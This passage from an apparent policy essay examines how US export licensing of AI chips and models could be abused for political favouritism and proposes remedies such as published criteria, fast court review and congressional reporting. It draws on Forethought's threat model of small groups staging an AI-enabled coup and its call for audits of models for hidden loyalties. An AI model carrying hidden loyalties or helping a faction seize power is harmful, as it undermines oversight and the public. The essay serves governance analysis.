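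| Approved list for the UAE | The Commerce Secretary can refuse to add it | It can receive any number of chips there |
| Case-by-case licences | Officials can delay until the project fails | Officials can approve quickly |
| Exclusion for five countries | Covers it if it is American | Covers it if it is American |

The company's relations with officials matter in every row except the last, because there BIS wrote a general rule that any American company can use.

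Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. It warns that a few of them could gain exclusive access to AI that is better than human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It does not recommend export controls, and its main argument does not depend on them. But it also warns that a leading developer could lobby for restrictions on its competitors, and adds in a footnote that national security "might offer plausible justification" for such restrictions. Applying this to export licensing requires a small inference.

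An allied company might warn officials that a rival's new model is dangerous. BIS could then send the rival a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. The rival would lose its foreign customers, and its foreign engineers would be barred from the model. Its American engineers could continue, so the letter would slow its research without stopping it. In Davidson's fast scenario, three years of progress happen in four months, so an 18-day restriction would span about five months of progress at recent rates. A court that ruled for the rival a year later could not restore its position.

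Officials could also use the threat of such a letter as leverage in an unrelated dispute. Forethought recommends contracts that let both the government and AI companies veto especially dangerous uses. A company that refuses to allow domestic surveillance is exercising such a veto, and refusing would be harder if the government could restrict its exports overnight. No public evidence shows that Lutnick sent the June letter for this reason, but Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms of this kind.

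Some resistance would remain. Bessent criticized Commerce in public, and Commerce's own investigators reportedly went to the FBI, though they all worked for the same president. But their objections became public long after Megaspeed had received its chips, which would be too late to stop a company that gains a decisive lead in a few months.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest reform would be to publish the criteria for restricting a model or approving a company. The R Street Institute objects that the June order had none, and that rules which look arbitrary encourage companies to game them or comply selectively. Companies can also game published thresholds, as Nvidia did by designing chips to fall just below them. Publishing the criteria might also reveal which abilities worry officials most. Officials could reduce both problems by keeping the technical tests secret while publishing who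 decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can appeal.

Court review would let a company challenge a decision that officials made for political reasons. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) makes this difficult because it exempts export control decisions from the general statute under which courts review federal agencies. Companies can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, but they cannot ordinarily ask a judge whether it was arbitrary.

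Judicial review takes time, and a model can be moved abroad before a judge rules. Congress could let an order take effect at once but have it expire unless a judge approves it within, say, 14 days. Federal courts already put roughly that limit on emergency orders they issue without hearing the other side. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so under this rule a judge would have had to examine the evidence before they ended. Judges tend to defer to officials on national security, and some of the evidence would be secret, so the rule would work better against a weak case than against a well-prepared pretext.

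Congress can already obtain a good deal of information. ECRA lets the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee request licence applications, though committees must generally keep confidential details private. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded records on chip sales to China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). In November, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on every AI chip shipment to China that Commerce had approved, according to Raw Story's *'Simply no way'* (2026). A former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations said the data raised doubts about the department's security reviews.

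The release is encouraging because the president's own party made it. But licensing records would not cover most of what a private group might do, since most of it needs no licence. Congress would learn more if it also required the administration to report promptly, with reasons, every is-informed letter to an AI company and every change to the UAE list. Companies would worry about leaks of commercial secrets, and the reports would do little to restrain an administration whose allies controlled both chambers of Congress.

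Rozenshtein and *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* both call for Congress to pass a statute for frontier models, with clear standards and a defined process. Such a statute could cover a dangerous model that never leaves the country, which export law cannot do. Officials would also no longer have to argue that a Canadian's question to a chatbot is an export. The essay favours putting civilian agencies in charge so that the military does not take over the process.

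Just Security's essay warns that a statute making the present arrangement mandatory would lock in the leading companies' advantages. OpenAI planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, and large companies can bear the expense more easily than small ones. Congress could limit this advantage by exempting developers below a high threshold, but it would have to keep adjusting the threshold as smaller models improved.

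Forethought's recommendations suggest what else the statute would need if it aimed to stop a few people from seizing power. Forethought wants developers to share information about their models' abilities with several independent parties, including both main political parties in the legislature, and to let outside auditors check models for hidden loyalties. It also suggests supporting AI development and chip supply in several countries, so that no single government controls everything. That conflicts with a licensing system built to keep chips under Washington's control. Wider access would make it harder for one group to dominate, but would also give China and other rivals more chances to obtain the technology. To limit that risk, Forethought proposes sharing the most dangerous abilities only with trusted bodies, and always with more than one.
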